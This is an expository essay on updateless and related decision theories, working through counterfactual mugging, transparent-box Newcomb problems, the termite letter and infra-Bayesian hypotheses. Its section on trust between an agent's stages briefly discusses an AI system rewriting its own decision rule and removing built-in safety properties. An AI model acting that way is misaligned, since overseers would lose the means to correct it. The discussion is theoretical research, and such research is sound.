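Let P(o) be the probability of observation o, and U(o, a) the expected payoff of performing act a after observing o. The ex ante value of a policy π is then the sum of P(o) × U(o, π(o)) over all observations. To prove that ex ante and interim choice agree, we change a policy at one observation at a time.

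1. Suppose that at some observation o with positive probability, an act a has a higher expected payoff than π(o).
2. Change π so that it prescribes a at o, and leave the rest alone. By the first condition, every observation keeps its probability. By the second, the payoffs after all other observations stay the same.
3. The worth of the policy rises by P(o) × (U(o, a) − U(o, π(o))), so π was not the best policy.
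4. Conversely, a policy that picks a best act at every observation makes each term of the sum as large as it can be, so no other policy is worth more.

An agent that maximizes expected payoff after observing o therefore does what a best policy prescribes there, without having to work out A(o′).

An agent that never updates its beliefs behaves in the same way when the conditions hold. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent sees the balls drawn one by one, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Suppose it uses only its prior to pick the function from past draws to predictions with the best average total score. The best function gives the same probabilities as conditioning, which are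 the share of red among the remaining balls: 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. There are 252 equally likely colour sequences, so the probabilities the agent gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, for a total score of about −7.98, compared with −10 for an agent that said 1/2 every time.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states the conditions more loosely. An agent that chooses by its prior will act as if it had updated on an observation when its choice after that observation has a negligible effect on the probabilities of observations and on its expected payoffs after the other observations.

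The neighbour breaks the second condition. If the agent leaves the umbrella on "low", it loses 4.5 on 40 mornings in 100 and gains 4 on the other 60, an average gain of 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6. But a broken condition doesn't always change the best act. If she paid 2 instead of 4, the agent would gain 1.2 and lose 1.8 on average, so it should still take the umbrella. The two ways of choosing lead to different acts only if she pays more than 3.

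### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard example in 2009. Omega, a very reliable predictor, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if Omega predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this beforehand.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$100 | −$10 | +$45 |
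| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The policy doesn't influence the coin, so the first condition holds. The second fails because the payoff on heads depends on A(tails). An agent that sees heads can work out A(tails) to find out whether it will get $100, but it has nothing to decide. An agent that sees tails has to decide whether to pay, and its payoff is −$10 if it pays and zero if it refuses.

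Paying can be better ex ante even if the coin is biased or the predictor is imperfect. If tails has probability q and Omega predicts perfectly, paying is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q on average, which is positive when q is below 10/11. If the coin is fair and Omega predicts correctly with probability r whatever the agent's policy, paying is worth 50r − 5 on average and refusing is worth 50(1 − r), so paying is better when r is above 0.55.

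Suppose the coin has landed tails and Omega asks for the money. If the agent had thought about the game before the flip, it would have committed to paying. Since then it has learned only how the coin landed, and the $45 figure already accounted for that possibility. The agent also couldn't have planned to pay and then kept its $10, because Omega predicts what it actually does on tails. The forum post *another attempt to explain udt* treats the choice as a single decision that affects equally weighted heads and tails worlds, so that paying wins more overall.

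The case against paying is that the agent knows the coin landed tails. The $100 was available only on heads, so paying now can't win it and is certain to lose $10. A refuser can accept everything in the table, including that being an agent that pays was better ex ante, and still ask why an average over two outcomes should guide someone who knows which one occurred.

This disagreement is partly about what the agent cares about. Dai's theory gives an agent preferences over how a whole collection of possible worlds turns out. If the agent still gives the heads world half the weight after seeing tails, paying gets it more of what it wants. That 50 per cent was originally the agent's degree of belief in heads, but now it has to represent how much the agent cares about the heads world. Demski and colleagues compare such an agent to a utilitarian who maximizes total welfare, with the agent's possible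 selves in place of different people. Someone who cares only about the world they are in will find the comparison unpersuasive, since their other possible self doesn't exist.

### Updateless decision theory and its repair

Dai's agent is a program that receives all its memories and observations as one input. The world is another program, or several possible ones, that call the agent's program at various points. For each possible output, the agent estimates how those programs would run if it gave that output on its present input, and it chooses the output with the best result. It doesn't set the probability of any world to zero. If a world never calls the agent with that input and doesn't otherwise depend on its answer, that world turns out the same for every output, so it doesn't affect the choice.

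Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as such a program, with larger sums. The agent starts with $100, Omega asks for all of it, and the possible reward is $10,000. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always ends up with $100.

Demski and colleagues give formulas for UDT1.0, the first version of the theory, and its successor, UDT1.1. The formulas are easiest to understand next to a rule that updates. E stands for the expected utility u under the prior.

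- Updating: choose the act a that maximizes E(u given A(o) = a and o).
- UDT1.0: choose the act a that maximizes E(u given A(o) = a).
- UDT1.1: choose the policy π that maximizes E(u given A = π), then perform π(o).

The agent doesn't yet know what A returns, so it can suppose "A(o) = a" for each act without contradicting anything it knows. On tails, the agent compares −$10 with zero if it follows the updating rule, and $45 with zero if it follows either of the other two rules.

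In 2010 Dai found a flaw in UDT1.0. Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose left or right. The copies can't communicate. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 has to consider what its choosing left would imply about copy 2. If it concludes that copy 2 would also choose left, then by symmetry choosing right implies that copy 2 chooses right, and both options are worth nothing. If it concludes that copy 2 would do the opposite, both options are worth $10. Either way, it needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first option on the list, which is left. But copy 2 runs the same program, so it also chooses left and they get nothing.

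A UDT1.1 agent sets its own number aside and compares all four policies.

| Act on "1" | Act on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | $0 |
| right | right | $0 |
| left | right | $10 |
| right | left | $10 |

This time the tie is between policies. Both copies choose the third row, since it comes first, and each then looks up its own number. Copy 1 goes left and copy 2 goes right. This works because they break ties the same way. If copy 2 had a different program that preferred the fourth row, both would go left.

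Not every UDT1.0 agent fails here. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister defines UDT1.0 with a "mathematical intuition", a function that gives the probability of each possible history of the world if the agent responds to a given input with a given output. The definition requires only that these probabilities add up to one. A designer could therefore build in the belief that copy 1 goes left and copy 2 goes right, and each copy would then act accordingly. But the designer would have solved the problem in advance, which UDT1.1 doesn't require.

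The earlier example, in which a predictor paid 10 for one constant policy and 5 for another, showed a related weakness. Demski and colleagues describe a version with memory loss. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, is told that this is its second try, and presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If UDT1.0 thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red, and an agent that reasons this way on both tries presses red twice and gets $5. The problem disappears if the agent isn't told which try it is on. Both presses are then responses to the same observation, so A returns the same button for both, and UDT1.0 picks green.

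UDT1.0 treats A(o′) as something to estimate. UDT1.1 chooses A(o′) together with A(o). This avoids the trap, but the number of policies to search quickly becomes unmanageable. Counterfactual mugging doesn't require that search, because the average payoff depends on only one act. The agent only has to judge that act by its effects in both worlds.

### What other decision theories recommend

*Newcomb's problem* helps distinguish the other theories. In the version that Barnett discusses in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a psychologist offers you $1,000 on Monday. The Friday before, he put $1,000,000 into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. He has predicted correctly for 199 of 200 people. He predicts the act you are now choosing, whereas Omega, if the coin lands heads,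 predicts what you would do on an observation you haven't made.

Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your act matter. You can't affect Friday's deposit, so you should accept the $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, your act matters as evidence about the deposit. If the psychologist is 99.5 per cent reliable whichever choice you make, refusing has an expected value of $995,000 and accepting has an expected value of $6,000, so you should refuse.

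In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails should not pay under either theory. It already knows that it won't get the $100, so paying neither causes nor indicates any gain. Under both theories, the agent can make this choice without knowing the value of A at another observation.

Causal and evidential decision theory can both favour committing in advance to pay, but they differ on how early the agent must do so. Suppose Omega scans the agent's brain on Sunday to make its prediction, flips the coin on Monday evening and asks for money on Tuesday. On Saturday, an agent following either theory would commit to paying if it could. On Monday morning, only the evidential agent would, because committing is evidence of what the scan found but can no longer affect the result. By Tuesday neither would, but a UDT agent pays without any earlier commitment.

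In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *functional decision theory* (2017), the agent considers what would follow if its decision function returned a different output. In Newcomb's problem that output determines both your act and the psychologist's prediction, so you should refuse the $1,000. In counterfactual mugging, whether the agent pays depends on which probabilities it uses. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the observation as an input to the function and leave the prior unchanged, so their agent pays. It would refuse if it updated its probabilities on tails. They prefer a version that compares whole policies and so, like UDT1.1, settles A at every observation.

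Barnett rejects functional decision theory because it requires supposing that a fixed function returns something other than what it returns, which is the contradiction that causes trouble for output counterfactuals. Barnett's alternative, *policy-based causal decision theory*, varies what kind of agent one is. It places a "policy" in the agent's causal model, upstream of both the act and any prediction of it, and the agent then considers what each policy would cause. Two policies count as different only if they prescribe different acts in the decision at hand, so the agent never has to specify A at other observations.

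An example that Barnett developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows why this restriction matters. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. People who preregistered last year get $100 off, but you can't remember whether you did. If you did, joining gains you $50, and if you didn't, it loses you $50. If the probability that you preregistered is p, the expected gain from joining is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so you should join only if p is at least 1/2. Someone who chose the best complete plan would choose "preregister and join" and then join even if p were close to zero, although choosing that plan today can't change whether they preregistered last year. An agent that evaluates its function at other points has to distinguish acts its present choice settles from acts it only has beliefs about.

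Barnett's theory recommends paying in counterfactual mugging only if the agent doesn't condition on having seen tails. Barnett accepts that the agent must not condition on some observations, and argues that this is necessary to take account of predictors. Elsewhere, though, Barnett counts the theory's use of the agent's current credences as an advantage over a rival theory. An agent that has seen tails and uses its current credences has no reason to pay.

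The rival that goes furthest in the other direction is Christopher Meacham's *cohesive expected utility theory* (2010). As Barnett presents it, the agent chooses a comprehensive strategy that assigns an act to every possible decision problem (a set of beliefs, desires and available acts). The agent rates strategies by its *ur-priors*, the credences it ought to have had before receiving any evidence. If the coin is fair and Omega reliable according to these credences, the strategy includes paying. Such an agent needs A for every situation it could be in, including ones where its beliefs and desires are different.

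Under *resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book, an agent should carry out a plan it has adopted even if it would no longer choose that plan. The agent has to consider other observations while making the plan, but afterwards it only needs the entry for what it observes. An agent that had planned to pay on tails should therefore pay. An agent that hears of the game only after the coin has landed has no plan to carry out, but under UDT it should act as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

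| Theory | What the agent compares | After tails | Whether it needs A at other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | effects of acts, given the observation | refuse | no, except to predict its later acts |
| Evidential | acts as evidence, given the observation | refuse | no, except to predict its later acts |
| UDT1.0 | single acts, by the prior | pay | an estimate, where payoffs depend on it |
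| UDT1.1 | whole policies, by the prior | pay | yes, all of it |
| Functional | outputs of its decision function | pay, if it keeps its prior | an estimate or all of it, depending on the version |
| Cohesive expected utility | strategies for every decision problem, by ur-priors | pay | yes, for every possible problem |
| Policy-based causal | policies that differ in the present decision | pay, if it ignores tails | no |
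| Resolute choice | plans, at the time of planning | pay, if it planned to | only while planning |

### Which prior to use and how much to forget

A theory that has the agent ignore some of its evidence must specify how much. Meacham's has the agent ignore all of it and use its ur-prior, the beliefs it would have before any evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether all rational agents share the same ur-prior. Barnett adds, following the philosopher Preston Greene, that Newcomb's problem calls for considering a different point in time rather than different evidence. The agent has to consider a choice that could still influence Friday's prediction, which it can do without pretending to have learned nothing since birth.

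A variation by Demski and colleagues suggests that the predictor's method determines how much evidence to ignore. In it, Omega uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and shows the agent practice flips before the one that counts. If there are ten practice flips and all land tails, the probability of tails on the next flip is 11/12, above the break-even point of 10/11.

In one version, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks what the agent would have done on tails after these same practice flips. Paying then yields $100 with probability 1/12 and costs $10 with probability 11/12, an average loss of about 83 cents. The agent should refuse to pay, so it does best to update on the practice flips but not on the final one.

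In the other version, Omega considers every set of practice flips the agent might have seen. On heads, Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the total prior probability of the sets after which the agent would pay. If the agent would also pay after one more set, with prior probability s, its average reward rises by $50s and its average cost by at most $10s. So the agent should pay whatever the practice flips showed, including ten tails in a row. The agent can work out which evidence to ignore if it knows Omega's method; otherwise, it needs a prior over predictors as well as over coins.

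The coin can also be a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. An agent with enough computing power can calculate the result, so it needs an earlier set of beliefs under which heads was still possible. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy for responding to the beliefs the inductor reaches after a longer run. The agent learns to pay as long as the coin is too hard for its early beliefs to settle.

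But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski suggests the first run could last for the logarithm of the full time. If the logarithm is in base 10, an agent with a million steps would choose its policy after six. A longer first run gives more sensible policies, but it also lets the agent work out how more of the coins land, and the agent then refuses to pay on those. Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on how long the first run should be.

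In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested that the agent could start with an even shorter run, and use its beliefs from that run to decide how the early beliefs should control the response to the later ones. Martín Soto replied that extra layers don't remove the trade-off between early beliefs, which are chaotic because they reflect too little information, and late beliefs, which are unsuitable because they reflect too much. To stop at the right point, the agent would already have to know which information it wanted to ignore. Demski thinks human intuitions about what to ignore should play a part, and that errors in both directions are serious, since an AI could give up control to beings we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

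Soto's argument seems right as a claim about all possible priors and predictors. But some stopping points could still work well for the predictors an agent is likely to meet, as in the version with the same practice flips, where the agent only has to ignore whatever Omega ignores.

### A rational act or a useful disposition

Everyone agrees that it would be good to be an agent that pays, but not that this makes the act of paying rational. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which nearly everyone who makes one choice ends up rich, while most of those who make the other get only $1,000. He still thinks the second choice is the rational one. Joyce similarly holds that a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem can envy the better options of people who would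 refuse the $1,000, but that she doesn't have those options herself.

Derek Parfit (1984) described a case in which a man benefits from becoming irrational. An armed robber threatens to shoot the man's children unless the man opens his safe, but may kill the family anyway so that nobody can report the robber's number plate. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber has less reason to fear him as a witness, so the robber flees. Parfit considers it rational to take the drug, even though it makes the man act irrationally afterwards.

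Barnett questions whether those later acts are irrational, since they belong to the course of action with the best outcome. This applies even to letting the robber escape unreported, the hardest part to accept because the family is safe by then. On Barnett's view, an agent that somehow survived without the drug should also keep quiet about the number plate, if that was part of the best plan.

Barnett's reply works better for predictors than for this robber. The robber can't read the man's policy, so he relies on the drug as visible proof that nobody will report him. Once he has gone, the man's silence no longer affects anything the robber did. But Omega's decision on heads depends on what the agent actually does on tails. If the agent could refuse to pay on tails and still receive $100 on heads, it would have no reason to pay.

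The dispute may therefore be partly about what people want a theory of rational choice for. Someone designing an agent for a world with predictors should build one that pays, while someone advising a person who has just seen tails can consistently say "keep the money". But a deterministic agent can't do both, because A(tails) has only one value, and if the agent keeps the money on tails, Omega doesn't reward it on heads.

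### Trust between an agent's stages

An agent that can change its own program can also take a designer's perspective. Before the coin lands, an agent that would refuse to pay on tails has a reason to rewrite itself so that it would pay. Demski and colleagues treat the agent at each decision as a separate stage, and say that one stage *trusts* another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that other stage. They want to know which decision rules an agent would keep, because a safety property built into an AI system is of little use if the system has a reason to remove it. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that follows it would modify itself beforehand to refuse the $1,000.

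Their first theorem states that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, assuming a fair world, where payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. A fair world may penalize an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++. For any self-modifying policy, there is another in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then acts as the modified version would have. The two policies look the same from outside, so they are worth the same in a fair world.

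Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because UDT1.1 settles every act in one computation and so no stage has to trust another. A realistic agent can't work out all its later acts in advance, so it needs a reason to trust a stage whose acts it can't yet predict. They therefore turn to UDT1.0, which chooses each act separately. Their second theorem assumes that the agent never falls into traps like the one with the red and green buttons, and they object that this amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

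The third theorem requires the agent to reason about its decision rule. It covers modifications that replace the act at a single other observation o′ with some fixed act, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a fair world, modifying the act at o′ is worth the same as pretending to modify it while A(o′) already is that act.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act now and an act at o′.
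3. The agent expects its own rule to do at least as well as that best combination when it picks the act at o′.
4. So the agent can leave A(o′) to the rule, and no modification of this kind is strictly better.

The agent can use this argument without knowing the value of A(o′). It only has to know that UDT1.0 will produce that value, and that choosing the act at o′ separately gives the same result as choosing it together with the present act. The second requirement excludes the coordination problems that UDT1.0 gets wrong.

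Step 3 is the weakest, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. The agent must know, or overestimate, how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present the theorems as mathematical sketches and don't yet have a version for agents with limited computing power. The early beliefs of such agents may be too poor to support the trust the proof requires.

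## When the observation itself depends on the answer

In counterfactual mugging, a coin determines what the agent sees, and only the payoff depends on its policy. In other problems, a predictor can work out what the agent would do on seeing something and then decide whether to show it. This breaks the other condition for ignoring unmade observations, that the policy doesn't affect how probable any observation is. The agent's answer at an observation can then rule out that same observation, whereas in games a player's early move can rule out a later one.

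### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Omega, a perfect predictor, puts $1,000 in a small box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in a big one. Both boxes are transparent. The agent looks at them, then takes either the big box alone or both. Omega fills the big box only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full. There are two possible observations, "full" and "empty", and four policies:

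| Act on "full" | Act on "empty" | Agent sees | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both | full | $1,000,000 |
| both | one box | empty | $0 |
| both | both | empty | $1,000 |

Agents that would take both boxes on "full" never see a full box, so they never act on that answer. That answer still costs them at least $999,000. The answer on "empty" changes the payoff only for these agents, by $1,000.

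An agent that sees a full box would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, as causal and evidential decision theory both recommend. An evidential agent would leave the small box if the big one were opaque, but here it can already see the million. Agents that follow either theory therefore find the big box empty and get $1,000. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of those who favoured taking one box agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applied to transparent boxes. They had argued that committing to one box is valuable, so few of them were evidential theorists. An agent that follows UDT takes only the big box when it sees that it is full, leaving the $1,000 in the small one.

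Omega has to predict A(full), the function's value at "full", rather than the act the agent ends up performing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) draws separate causal graphs for these two versions. If Omega tried to fill the box exactly when the agent would go on to take one box, the contents and the act would depend on each other. For an agent that takes one box on "full" and both on "empty", Omega could correctly leave the box either full or empty. For an agent with the opposite policy, neither would be correct. Predicting A(full) avoids this circularity because A(full) has a value before Omega fills anything.

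Omega's rule can also depend on what the agent would do at the other observation. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* discusses a version in which Omega leaves the big box empty exactly when the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take one box on "empty" and both on "full", which yields $1,001,000. The agent gets the million because it would give up the $1,000 if it saw the big box empty, but it never sees that. In the original version, it does have to give up the $1,000.

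### The hitchhiker and the termite letter

*Parfit's hitchhiker*, a problem based on an example of Derek Parfit's, has the same structure as the original version. An agent is stranded in the desert. A driver who predicts perfectly will take it to town only if it would pay him on arrival. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong has the agent lose 50 if it pays and 1,000,000 if it stays in the desert. An agent that reaches town has already been rescued, so in the interim it does better to keep its money. But an agent that would keep its money never reaches town. Leong reports a consensus on the forum LessWrong that one ought to pay.

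In the *termite letter* problem, often called XOR blackmail, a homeowner who would pay on receiving the letter is more likely to receive it. The house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cause $10,000 of damage. Omega knows whether the house has termites and predicts whether the owner would pay if a letter asked for $100. The letter states that either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Omega sends it only if this is true.

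| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | letter, lose $100 | no letter, lose $10,000 | $199 |
| Refuse | no letter, lose nothing | letter, lose $10,000 | $100 |

Owners who would pay receive the letter 99 times in 100, and owners who would refuse receive it once in 100. Both groups' houses have termites equally often. Refusing is therefore better ex ante by $99, the average amount that owners who would pay lose to Omega.

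An evidential agent pays, because paying after the letter arrives indicates that there are no termites, and $100 is less than $10,000. A causal agent refuses, since paying doesn't remove termites. This time the causal agent ends up better off.

The letter also reverses the order in which an agent can compute its two functions. The barometer agent first found B(low) and then used it to choose A(low). With the letter, the probability of termites is 0 for an owner who pays and 1 for an owner who refuses, so B(letter) depends on A(letter). An agent that needs its beliefs before it can choose can therefore compute neither. Comparing the two rows of the table avoids this problem because it uses only the prior.

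### An input that represents an impossible situation

Suppose an agent would take both boxes if it saw a full box. If the predictor is perfect, the statement "this agent sees a full box" contradicts the rules of the problem, and anything follows from a contradiction. But Omega can't decide whether to fill the box without predicting what the agent would do if it saw a full one.

Leong raises the difficulty for a hitchhiker who never pays. It disappears if the driver occasionally errs. For example, he might draw a number from 1 to 10,000 and give everyone a lift when it is 1. Even if he draws 120, we can imagine that he drew 1 and the hitchhiker arrived in town. Leong objects to treating every perfect predictor as if it had such a small chance of error, because an agent may reasonably want to act differently with a perfect predictor than with a nearly perfect one. Another idea is that the driver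 checks whether the agent's presence in town is logically coherent. But then it is unclear what it would mean to commit to not paying in an impossible situation, especially as all contradictory situations seem to be the same.

His solution is to give the agent a representation of the situation instead of the situation itself:

1. List the worlds that the problem allows, leaving out the agent's decision: (1) waiting in the desert, (2) in town, (3) left in the desert.
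2. List the observations that go with each. They include the rules of the problem, as if an oracle had told the agent about them.
3. Give the agent a fixed procedure that turns observations into the number of a world. The sight of the town becomes 2.
4. Treat the agent's decision algorithm as a function from these numbers to acts.

The hitchhiker who never pays returns "don't pay" on input 2, although this agent would never receive that input in a consistent world. The driver's prediction is this output. Leong concludes that "it is meaningful to ask what the agent would do given an impossible input", but not what it would do in an impossible situation.

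Leong later noticed that UDT already relies on something very similar. He thought his version showed more clearly that a policy has entries even for observations the agent could not make without contradiction, and that predictors respond to those entries.

If Omega predicts by running the agent's program on "full", the program receives that input even if the agent never faces a real full box. An agent that seems to see a full box might then be the run inside Omega's prediction, in which case its answer determines whether Omega fills the real box. But Omega could also prove what the program returns on "full" without running it, and the output would be the same.

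The proposal's third step assumes that we know which input represents which situation, but this is hard to determine. A hitchhiker who knows that it never pays, and then sees the town, might conclude that the driver makes mistakes. Its response would then be to a different problem. Leong tries to prevent this by making the driver's perfection part of the input. The agent can then recognize that the situation described is impossible for it, but it still returns an act. Leong allows that the agent's model of the world might be wrong, in which case the commitment could matter.

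The evidence that predicts an act may also come from the agent's own reasoning, which makes it harder to separate the agent from its input. Some proposed agents follow a rule to perform a different act if they ever prove they will perform a certain one. If their proofs are reliable, they never find such a proof, so the rule specifies a response to a state that cannot occur. That state would be a step in the agent's reasoning, so no outside party could supply it as an observation.

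A reader commenting on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* suggested avoiding impossible cases, so that the agent never has to reason about decisions it doesn't make. Instead of deriving the consequences of each possible decision, the agent would try to prove that it wins, given that it provably makes some particular decision. Leong replied that the hitchhiker problem still needs a definition of what the driver predicts. Without one, an agent that never pays could still get to town and keep its money. This reply seems right, because the difficulty is in stating the problem, before anyone tries to solve it.

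Leong's proposal is less helpful for impossible suppositions that aren't about an agent's input. For the question "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?", he says his method avoids the contradiction but gives little guidance on how to answer such questions in general.

### Hypotheses that take a policy as input

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor developed, includes the agent's policy in its hypotheses about the world. It is meant for agents in worlds too complicated for them to model exactly. A hypothesis maps each policy to a set of probability distributions over *histories*, which are complete sequences of acts and observations. The agent rates a policy by the worst expected payoff that any distribution in its set gives. (The full theory uses a more general kind of object than these sets. Its developers call the map from policies a "belief function", but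 it has nothing to do with B.)

The theory distinguishes three kinds of hypothesis by how the policy can affect what happens:

- In a *causal* hypothesis, the environment responds to each act as the agent performs it and has no access to the rest of the policy.
- In a *pseudocausal* hypothesis, the world starts with a "destiny", a complete history that includes the agent's own acts. The policy matters only because it contradicts some destinies.
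- In an *acausal* hypothesis, the outcome may depend on the policy in any way, including on acts assigned to observations that never occur.

Every causal hypothesis is also pseudocausal, and every hypothesis counts as acausal in this broad sense.

A destiny may specify that the owner pays on receiving the termite letter, while the owner's policy is to refuse. If the letter arrives, the owner's refusal contradicts the destiny. The theory assigns this impossible branch the best possible value, which is called the *Nirvana trick*. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, and a branch with the best possible value can't make a policy look bad. The trick therefore makes the agent focus on destinies that its policy would fulfil, instead of encouraging wishful thinking.

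For the letter, the hypothesis contains one distribution in which Omega expects payment and another in which it expects refusal. The best possible loss is zero. Asterisks mark the impossible branches.

| Policy | Expected loss if Omega expects payment | Expected loss if Omega expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 199 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0* = 0 | 199 |
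| Refuse | 0.99 × 0* + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 | 100 |

The agent refuses, and its worst cases equal the losses that the two policies really have.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that the infra-Bayesian agent looks like an evidential agent that gives no credence to wrong predictions, disguised by the Nirvana trick. That is a fair description when the boxes are opaque, since both agents take only the big one. But after receiving the termite letter, an evidential agent pays even if it is certain that Omega never errs, while the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

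The trick can itself lead to bad decisions, as a version of the cosmic ray problem shows. Going left is worth 0.4 and going right 0.5, but either is worth 0 if a cosmic ray has corrupted the agent's decision. Suppose the hypothesis is a single distribution in which the agent goes left with probability 0.999, and goes right with probability 0.001 because of a ray. If the best possible value is 1, then with the trick, going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006, and going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent goes right because the hypothesis gave this a low probability. The same reasoning might lead it to take a disastrous action because it had been sure that it would not take that action.

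Adding a second distribution fixes this by leaving the agent's choice open. In this distribution, the agent goes right with probability 0.999, and a ray sends it left otherwise. The worst case for going left is still 0.4006, but for going right it is now 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005, so the agent goes right for a good reason. In general, for each policy, the set needs a distribution in which the agent probably follows that policy. Some versions of the theory make impossible branches infinitely valuable, and their agents would choose any policy that no distribution in the set makes certain.

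### Where the cases belong

For each case, the table shows the narrowest kind of hypothesis that can describe it and whether an agent that reasons with destinies chooses a best policy when it faces the case once.

| Case | Kind | Best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer | causal | yes |
| Neighbour who pays on "high" for leaving on "low" | pseudocausal | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | pseudocausal | yes |
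| Termite letter | pseudocausal | yes |
| Transparent boxes, rule about "empty" | acausal | yes |
| Transparent boxes, rule about "full" | acausal | not reliably |
| Hitchhiker with a perfect driver | acausal | not reliably |

Newcomb's original problem is causal under this classification because the agent observes nothing before it chooses. The rule that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000 describes an ordinary environment.

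In the pseudocausal cases, the agent sometimes performs the act the prediction is about. The coin sometimes lands tails, the barometer sometimes reads "low", and some letters arrive under either policy. But when the predictor's rule depends on what the agent would do on seeing "full", an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full box, so its history doesn't record the answer that left the box empty.

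Consider an agent that would take one box on "full" and both on "empty". It deserves the million. But the destiny "the box is empty, the agent takes both and gets $1,000" doesn't contradict its policy, since that is what it would do with an empty box. Its worst case is therefore $1,000. The same calculation for all four policies gives:

| Act on "full" | Act on "empty" | Real payoff | Worst case by destinies |
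|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| one box | both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| both | one box | $0 | $0 |
| both | both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes both boxes on seeing "empty" and is indifferent about what to do on seeing "full". *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* points out that the agent expects an empty box whatever its policy. Similarly, being left in the desert is consistent with both paying and refusing to pay in town, so both of the hitchhiker's policies have a worst case of losing 1,000,000.

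The post excludes this failure by requiring a best policy that differs from each worse policy in at least one history the worse policy can produce. Taking both boxes on "full" and "empty" is worse than taking one on "full" and both on "empty", but the two policies differ only on "full", which never occurs under the worse one. The post calls this condition pseudocausality too, although it is weaker than the requirement for a pseudocausal hypothesis. The transparent boxes with the rule about "empty" satisfy only the weaker condition. By a theorem in the post, if an agent repeatedly faces a problem that meets the weaker condition, the agent's optimal expected loss approaches the lowest loss that the problem allows.

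A small chance of error also restores the right answer, if there are enough repetitions. Suppose Omega fills the big box one time in a hundred even for an agent that would take both on "full". A destiny in which Omega always expects the agent to take both now includes an occasional full box. An agent that takes one box on "full" contradicts this destiny the first time it sees one. The probability of seeing no full box is about 37 per cent over 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 0.004 per cent over 1,000. With enough rounds, the agent will almost certainly contradict the pessimistic destiny, so taking one box on "full" and both on "empty" becomes the best policy.

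One defense of the restriction to destinies is that no real agent is certain which problem it faces, so an agent that sees something that should have been impossible ought to suspect that it is in a different problem. This defense is reasonable for an agent that meets the same predictor many times. It helps the hitchhiker less, because someone dying in a desert can't count on many more lifts, and in a single round the pessimistic destiny keeps nearly all its weight.

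With an acausal hypothesis, the agent chooses correctly in the transparent boxes problem the first time. The hypothesis attaches a policy to each destiny, so "empty, takes both, gets $1,000" is possible only for agents that would also take both boxes on "full". For any other agent, that whole destiny gets the best value, which leaves $1,000,000 as the worst case for taking one box on "full". It is unclear how the agent could learn such a hypothesis, since its observations never show which policy is attached.

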